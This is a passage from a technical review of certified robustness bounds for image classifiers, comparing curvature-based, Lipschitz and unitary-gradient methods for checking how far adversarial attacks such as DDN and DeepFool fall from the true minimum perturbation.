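Brau and colleagues tested the bound directly by looking for adversarial examples closer than t/ρ* to images within the estimated σ. They ran DDN, DeepFool, PGD and the fast gradient method with perturbations limited to that size. The attacks found no such examples on MNIST or GTSRB, but found some on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The paper gives inconsistent counts for these two datasets, with one image each in the text but three and five in the caption of the corresponding plot. A separate comparison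 with the reference distances implies two violations on MNIST, one each on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and four on GTSRB. The MNIST and GTSRB violations may come from the iterative penalty attack, which helped set the reference distances but wasn't among the four attacks in the first test.

Violations are rare by any of these counts, but the test is easier to pass than it looks. The estimated σ is the smallest reference distance at which the factor failed in the 60% sample, so no image in that sample can violate the bound below that distance. Only the other 40% test the estimate. If they contain 40% of the images within σ, the violations in the second comparison are between 0.3% and 1.3% of the images that could have produced one. Even one violation proves that the true σ is smaller than the estimate.

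The same images were used to compare t/ρ* with CLEVER, a score that estimates a Lipschitz constant from sampled gradients. CLEVER is meant to be a lower bound, but on CIFAR-10 it exceeded the reference distance for 48.9% of images, compared with 0.12% for t/ρ*. On the other three datasets, CLEVER exceeded the reference distance for 32% to 67% of images, and t/ρ* did so for at most 0.54%.

The comparison shows that CLEVER is unreliable with very few evaluations, but it gives little evidence about CLEVER as people normally use it. Brau and colleagues allowed each method 20 evaluations per class, to match what the line search needs, whereas the recommended number for CLEVER is 512,000. With only 20 samples, CLEVER's score will usually be too high. Their choice of images also favoured the line search, because they set the cut-off at σ according to where the line search starts to fail.

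### An estimated σ doesn't certify anything

The theorem turns t into a proved lower bound only if somebody has proved a value for σ. Brau and colleagues acknowledge that they have no results on the accuracy of their estimate and that the derivatives in the formula for σ are hard to obtain for general networks. Their experiments therefore don't certify an error factor for DDN, or any other attack, on any image.

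Both sources of error make the estimate too large. More images can only reveal violations closer to the boundary, which would lower the estimate. And if the three reference attacks all miss the nearest adversarial example, the true distance is smaller than the reference, and a violation can go unnoticed. For example, if t is 0.12 and the reference is 0.10, the measured ratio is 1.2, well within ρ*. But if the true distance is 0.02, the true ratio is 6, which is a violation, so σ can't be more than 0.02.

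This would happen on the one-dimensional network from earlier. The line search returns about 1.0, as the attacks did, so the reference matches t and the input counts as evidence for a large σ. But the left boundary is only 0.3 away. Inputs just to the right of −0.2 are 0.1 from the left boundary and 1.2 from the right one, and the margin there does not fall towards the left boundary, so the true σ is only 0.1. The correct σ gives a valid but weak lower bound of 0.1 at x, whereas an estimate of 0.7 or more would give 0.68, more than twice the true distance.

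Using the estimate to judge DDN would also be partly circular, since DDN supplied some of the reference distances.

Kinks are also a problem for the theorem. This small network has a single ReLU, with a kink at −0.2 where the gradient jumps, so no finite H exists. The same is true of ReLU networks in general and of networks with max pooling, such as the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks in the tests. Brau and colleagues reply that one can treat the network as a rounded version of some smooth function. Such a function exists, but it has to bend sharply at every kink. If a ReLU's slope rises from 0 to 1 over a width of 0.001, the curvature there is 1,000. With a smallest gradient length of 1, the published formula then gives a guaranteed radius of only 0.000135.

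### Bounds from curvature without a tube

*Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2024) gives a simpler way to derive a lower bound for a smooth network with a known curvature bound, using a single gradient. The paper doesn't cite the theorem about the tube, but its result serves the same purpose and doesn't require unique nearest points or a gradient that is nowhere zero.

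Let m be the margin at x and G the length of its gradient there. Over a distance r the margin can fall by at most Gr + ½Hr², where the second term allows for the gradient getting steeper on the way. It therefore stays positive up to

b(x) = (√(G² + 2Hm) − G) / H.

The same reasoning also gives an upper bound. Straight against the gradient, the margin falls by at least Gr − ½Hr², so if 2Hm is no larger than G², it must reach zero by

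r = (G − √(G² − 2Hm)) / H.

This point is on the same line that the line search follows, so t(x) is never larger than this r. The bound proves that an adversarial example exists, and it requires running the network only at x. For two classes, the upper bound is at most 1 + √2 (about 2.41) times the lower bound whenever both exist, and the bounds approach each other as H shrinks. With more classes, Entesari and colleagues apply the formulas to each rival class separately and take the smallest distance.

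They tested both bounds on CIFAR-10 with a six-layer network trained to have low curvature, which classified 56.19% of the test images correctly. At a Euclidean perturbation size of 36/255, or about 0.14, the lower bound certified 47.16% of the images as robust. The upper bound proved that another 6.45% had an adversarial example within that size, so the true robust accuracy was between 47.16% and 49.74%. An ordinary PGD attack reduced the upper limit on robust accuracy to 48.46%. The upper bound therefore makes an attack unnecessary for some images but doesn't replace it for the rest, while the lower bound can certify that an image is robust, which an attack can't do.

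An earlier method goes further and sometimes proves the exact minimum. *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (Singla and Feizi, 2020) uses the dual bound q(μ) from earlier, which requires the global minimum of ‖δ‖² + μ · m(x + δ). A curvature bound can make that minimum easy to find. The squared distance curves upwards at a rate of 2 in every direction, and μ times the margin can curve downwards at a rate of at most μH. If μ is at most 2/H, the sum is therefore convex and every local minimum is global. If the minimizing δ also puts x + δ on the decision boundary, then x + δ is the nearest boundary point to x.

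This happens when d(x) is at most 1/H times the gradient's length at the nearest boundary point. The published tube reaches only 0.135 times as far, even if the gradient is no shorter anywhere else. Inside the tube, the theorem still allows a factor of 1.461.

All of these bounds can be worked out for the two-pixel example, where DeepFool returned 0.541.

| Lower bound | b(x) | Certified error factor for DeepFool |
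|---|---|---|
| Tube theorem, published radius | 0.067 | 8.0 |
| Tube theorem, radius from the Euclidean derivation | 0.256 | 2.1 |
| Margin, gradient and curvature at x | 0.411 | 1.32 |
| Convex dual problem | 0.442 | 1.22 |

The last bound equals d(x), so DeepFool's true error is 1.22. The dual multiplier here is 0.43, and the problem stays convex for multipliers up to 1.

On MNIST, Singla and Feizi found provably nearest points for 44.17% of the test images on a two-layer network, 22.59% on a three-layer one and 19.53% on a four-layer one. These points are nearest on the boundary with the runner-up class. Another class's boundary could be closer, so finding the nearest point overall would require repeating the calculation for every other class. The networks had smooth sigmoid activations, and a penalty during training kept their curvature low. Without the penalty, the shares were 2.24%,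 0.12% and 0.01%. For deeper networks, the computed H was far above the largest curvature observed on test images, which makes the certificates weak even where the network may be fairly smooth. The method doesn't apply to ReLU networks in this form, although Singla and Feizi adapt it to two-layer ones by using a quadratic function as a lower bound on the margin.

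## Networks built so that the error can be bounded cheaply

On an ordinary network, the regularity that a proof needs is either missing or takes a lot of computation to establish. The product of layer norms gives a Lipschitz constant that is far too large, ReLUs have no curvature bound, and nobody has proved a value for the radius σ in the boundary-geometry theorem of Brau and colleagues. One can instead design the network to have a known constant. A lower bound b(x) on the minimum adversarial distance then takes little computation, and dividing an attack's distance by b(x) gives a certified error factor for DDN, ALMA or any other attack on that network.

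### A Lipschitz constant of 1

If every layer has a spectral norm of at most 1 and no activation increases distances, the product of the layer norms is at most 1 at any depth. A perturbation δ then moves the vector of scores by at most ‖δ‖. The gap between two scores can change by √2 times as much, because one score can fall by 0.71 while the other rises by 0.71. Hence

b(x) = m(x) / √2,

or m(x)/(L√2) for a network with Lipschitz constant L. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on such networks, stress that this takes a single forward pass.

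Suppose the two highest scores are 1.9 and 1.2. The margin is 0.7, so b(x) is 0.495. If DDN finds an adversarial example at distance 0.60, its certified error factor is 0.60/0.495, or about 1.21. The bound needs no extra passes because DDN already starts by running the network at x. An attack could also stop once its best distance is within, say, 10% of b(x).

Dividing all of a network's scores by its Lipschitz constant gives it a constant of 1 without changing any decision, but it shrinks the margin by the same factor and leaves b(x) unchanged. Training therefore also has to reward large margins. A common loss is max(0, √2ε − m(x)), which stops penalising an image once it is certified at radius ε. For ε = 0.5, that requires a margin of 0.71.

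The tutorial compares two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary 56-layer residual network has a margin of 10.2, but that margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network has a margin of only 0.34, 30 times smaller, but this guarantees that there is no adversarial example within a radius of about 0.24, more than three times the distance for the ordinary network.

### Building the layers

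Most designs use orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector. An early method added a penalty to the training loss that pulls each weight matrix towards orthogonality. The resulting matrices are close to orthogonal but not exactly orthogonal, so the Lipschitz constant is only approximately 1.

A stricter method computes the weights from free parameters, using a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix. One such formula is exp(θ − θᵀ), where θ is any square matrix and exp is the matrix exponential. For a layer with two inputs and two outputs, the result is a rotation. Training can set the rotation to any angle without stretching the input. Other methods train the weight matrix directly and change the optimiser so that each step moves from one orthogonal matrix to another.

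A ReLU activation never increases distances, but it can make a network much less steep than the limit allows. For example, |z| equals max(0, z) + max(0, −z), where the weights into the two ReLUs have norm √2, and so do the weights out of them. Scaling both norms down to 1 gives |z|/2, which has half the permitted slope. Many designs instead apply the absolute value directly or sort the neurons in pairs, because both operations preserve lengths.

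Attention, the central operation in transformers, doesn't fit this scheme. It multiplies functions of the input together, so there is no fixed limit on how much its output can change per unit of distance between inputs. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

The bound is only as reliable as the computation of the constant. Some designs divide each matrix by an estimate of its spectral norm from the power method, which approaches the true norm from below. If every layer of a 20-layer network has a true norm of 1.01 instead of 1, the constant can be as high as 1.22, and the reported b(x) can be 22% too large. The tutorial describes worse failures that researchers who formally verified a certifier of this kind found in an earlier implementation. In one demonstration, the flawed program certified 98.42% of MNIST test images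 at radius 1.58 although adversarial examples existed within that radius. An attack that succeeds at a distance below b(x) exposes such an error.

### A gradient of length 1

With a Lipschitz constant of 1, the margin can still change more slowly than the distance to the boundary, and where it does, b(x) is smaller than that distance. The ideal margin would be a signed distance function, which equals the distance to the boundary in size and is positive on one side and negative on the other.

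*Pay attention to your loss* (2021) points out that every two-class classifier has a signed distance function that makes exactly the same decisions. For the one-dimensional network from earlier, with boundaries at +1.0 and −0.3, this function equals 0.3 at the input and decreases to the left. DDN and DeepFool would follow it straight to the nearer boundary, which they missed on the original network. Computing the function for an existing network means solving the original minimum-norm problem at every input, but its existence shows that a tight bound doesn't in principle require a different decision boundary.

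Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2023), in *Robust-by-Design Classification via Unitary-Gradient Neural Networks*, tried to train a network that approximates one. They rely on a partial converse: if a smooth margin has a gradient of length 1 on an open set containing the boundary, it equals the signed distance near the boundary. The nearest adversarial example is then

x − m(x) · ∇m(x),

a single step of length m(x) against the gradient.

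Only affine functions are smooth with a gradient of length 1 everywhere, so a useful network needs kinks. Kinks can be harmless, as in ‖x‖ − 1, which is the exact signed distance to the unit sphere and has its only kink at the centre. But they can also make the output smaller than the distance. Suppose the margin at x is 0.5 and always rises or falls at a rate of 1. To the right of x, it falls to 0.4 and then rises again. To the left, it rises to 0.6 and then falls, reaching zero at a distance of 0.7 from x. The network's output of 0.5 is therefore a valid lower bound on the true distance of 0.7.

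Brau and colleagues get a unit gradient for every pair of classes by using orthogonal layers, length-preserving activations, and a last layer in which the difference between any two classes' weight vectors has length 1. Perpendicular weight vectors of length 1/√2 have this property. The factor √2 then disappears from the certificate, and b(x) equals m(x). No layer may have more outputs than inputs, so the network gains channels only by rearranging pixels.

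They compared this network with three earlier 1-Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10. One test used the iterative penalty attack from their study of boundary geometry, without pixel limits, and another used DDN with pixel limits. They report the ratio of the lower bound to the attack distance, averaged over the correctly classified images on which the attack converged. The factors below are the inverses of those averages.

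| Network | Accuracy, standardised pixels | Error factor, penalty attack | Accuracy, raw pixels | Error factor, DDN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet9 | 78.7% | 3.8 | 66.4% | 2.9 |
| LargeConvNet | 79.0% | 2.3 | 72.2% | 2.2 |
| LipConvNet5 | 78.0% | 1.9 | 68.8% | 1.7 |
| Unitary-gradient network | 72.7% | 1.04 | 70.4% | 1.4 |

This gives a certified check of DDN in the Euclidean norm, which the comparisons with exact solvers did not. On the unitary-gradient network, DDN's distances were typically at most about 1.4 times the minimum. Its actual error may be much smaller, because the lower bound ignores pixel limits, which push the nearest valid image further away. The penalty attack had no such limits, and its factor of 1.04 means that both the attack's distances and the bound were close to the true minimum. The larger factors for the other networks probably come mostly from loose bounds, since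 the same attack did well on the unitary-gradient network.

### A known curvature bound

A curvature bound H works without orthogonal layers or a small gradient. For a two-class network with margin 1 at x, a gradient of length 2 there and H = 1, the formulas of Entesari and colleagues show that no perturbation shorter than √6 − 2 ≈ 0.449 can succeed, and that moving straight against the gradient reaches the boundary within a distance of 2 − √2 ≈ 0.586.

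The minimal distance therefore lies between 0.449 and 0.586, a range found without running an attack. If an attack returns 0.52, that distance is at most 0.52/0.449 = 1.16 times the minimum. These three numbers can't give a narrower range, because they allow both a margin that falls as 1 − 2u − ½u², which reaches zero at 0.449, and one that falls as 1 − 2u + ½u², which reaches zero at 0.586.

Singla and Feizi's dual method can narrow the range further by running the network at other points. It minimises ‖δ‖² + μ · m(x + δ) over δ, and the minimum is a lower bound on d(x)². As explained earlier, this problem is convex for every multiplier μ from 0 to 2/H. Convexity depends only on how sharply m curves downward, so H can be a bound on downward curvature alone.

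With H = 1, the multiplier may go up to 2. For the margin 1 − 2u − ½u², three choices give:

| Multiplier μ | Minimising u | Margin there | Certified lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.100 | 0.105 | 0.784 | 0.299 |
| 0.500 | 0.667 | −0.556 | 0.408 |
| 0.367 | 0.449 | 0 | 0.449 |

All three bounds are valid. A positive margin at the minimising point means μ is too small, and a negative one means it is too large, so bisection finds the best value. At μ = 0.367, the minimising point lies on the boundary. It is an adversarial example whose distance from x equals the lower bound, so d(x) is exactly 0.449.

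The method doesn't always find the exact minimum. If the margin is still positive when μ reaches 2/H, the method gives a lower bound but no adversarial example. For two classes, it is certain to find the minimum when H times the margin is below three eighths of the squared gradient length at x. The nearest boundary point is then so close that the gradient there still has at least half its original length, which keeps the required multiplier below 2/H. In the example, H times the margin is 1 and the limit is 1.5, so the method would find the exact minimum, which gives the attack's exact error.

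Singla and Feizi allow up to 30 multipliers with 20 gradient steps each. That comes to about 1,200 passes per rival class, comparable to a 600-iteration run of DDN.

A usable H is harder to get. It is computed from the weights, and for deep networks the formula contains products of layer norms, so it is loose in the same way as before. On a three-layer MNIST network with sigmoid activations, adding H to the training loss raised the average certified distance from 0.07 to 1.08 and lowered accuracy from 98.37% to 97.71%. CROWN gave 0.25 on the network trained without H and 0.40 on the one trained with it, so the curvature certificate was worthwhile only when the network had been trained for it.

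### The cost in accuracy

How much these constraints reduce accuracy depends heavily on the dataset and the radius. In the table, certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and certifies at the given Euclidean radius.

| Network | Dataset | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low curvature, two layers (Singla and Feizi, 2020) | MNIST | 98.68% | 69.79% | 1.58 |
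| Low curvature, four layers (Singla and Feizi, 2020) | MNIST | 95.60% | 53.19% | 1.58 |
| ReLU, two layers, trained with CROWN bounds (same study) | MNIST | 89.49% | 44.96% | 1.58 |
| Low curvature, six layers (Entesari and colleagues, 2024) | CIFAR-10 | 56.19% | 47.16% | 0.14 |

By default, Singla and Feizi certify against the runner-up class only, so certifying against every class could lower their figures. The CIFAR-10 result shows that these networks lose more accuracy on harder images. Ordinary networks passed 90% accuracy there more than a decade ago. A perturbation of length 0.14, spread evenly over the image, changes each value by less than one grey level.

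In the 2023 comparison on CIFAR-10, the best of the earlier 1-Lipschitz networks reached 79% accuracy and the unitary-gradient network 72.7%. Brau and colleagues raised the unitary-gradient network's accuracy to 78.5% by enlarging the images from 32 by 32 to 256 by 256 pixels. On these images it had higher certified accuracy than the earlier networks at every radius up to 0.5, but the comparison favours it. Turning each pixel into an 8 by 8 block multiplies the distance between two images by eight, so a radius of 0.5 on the large images corresponds to about 0.06 on the originals. The earlier networks did not benefit from this because they first shrank the images back by keeping one pixel from each block.

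Size was also a long-standing obstacle. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) report in *LipNeXt* that most earlier certified systems of this kind had at most 32 million parameters, and that their accuracy fell markedly on ImageNet. LipNeXt models have 1 to 2 billion parameters. Training updates their orthogonal matrices directly, using a short approximation of the matrix exponential at most steps. It then replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of every epoch to correct the small errors this approximation introduces. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution preserves all distances only if it shifts the image, possibly with a change of sign, so they use plain shifts instead of convolutions.

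Hu and colleagues report the best ordinary and certified accuracy to date for Lipschitz-based methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. On ImageNet, they improve certified accuracy by up to 8 percentage points at radius 1, and the gains continue as the network grows.

Adversarial training is the main alternative for people who don't need a proof of robustness. According to the tutorial, the best such result on CIFAR-10 is 74% robust accuracy, after training on 300 million generated images. The tutorial gives no norm or radius for this figure, so it isn't directly comparable with the Euclidean results above. The 74% is also an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, whereas certified accuracy is a lower bound.

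More training data helps certified networks too. The tutorial cites a gain of up to 8 percentage points from generated images. It also cites a 2025 study in which each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5% to certified accuracy. At that rate, a gain of 20% would take 16 times as many images.

It isn't clear how much of the loss of accuracy is unavoidable. Some 1-Lipschitz designs can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output. One such function is the signed distance to a two-class classifier's decision boundary, which keeps the classifier's decisions and gives tight certificates. Brau and colleagues know of no similar approximation theorem for functions with several outputs. Training also may not find a function that the network can represent. Even if a boundary separates the classes perfectly, images close to it can't have large certificates.

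### What a certificate on a special network is worth

A certified factor of 1.04 on a unitary-gradient network is weak evidence about the same attack on an ordinary network. Near the decision boundary of an ideal unitary-gradient network, one gradient step leads to the nearest adversarial example, so almost any gradient attack should do well. Attacks are most likely to fail where the gradient points the wrong way or the margin drops suddenly, and these designs remove some of that irregularity. Determining DDN's error on an existing ReLU network still requires bounding the distance on that network.

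A Lipschitz constant of 1 doesn't make the attacks reliable, though. Dividing the one-dimensional network's margin by 12 gives it a Lipschitz constant of 1, but DDN still goes right and returns about 1.0. The certified lower bound is 0.083, so the error factor is at most 12, while the true factor is 3.3. The certificate is correct that the attack may be far off, but we can't tell from it how much of the gap is the attack's error and how much is looseness in the bound. Attacks can also fail badly on networks designed to be certified, as the Carlini–Wagner attack did on the certifiably trained MNIST network in the ALMA study.

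That makes such networks useful for testing attack code. AttackBench could identify a bad implementation of an attack only because a better one was in the pool. On a network with tight certificates, a fault would be visible even if every attack in the pool shared it. The test works in the Euclidean norm and on networks too large for an exact solver. Passing it would rule out gross errors in the code, but would not show that the attack works well on less regular networks.

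The objection doesn't apply to somebody who plans to deploy the special network itself, since the certificate covers that network. But b(x) already guarantees its robustness, and the attack only shows how much larger the true distance might be. If b(x) is 0.30 and DDN returns 0.31, a better proof could raise the bound by at most 0.01. If DDN returns 0.90, either the proof is weak or DDN has missed a closer adversarial example, and we can't tell which from these two numbers.
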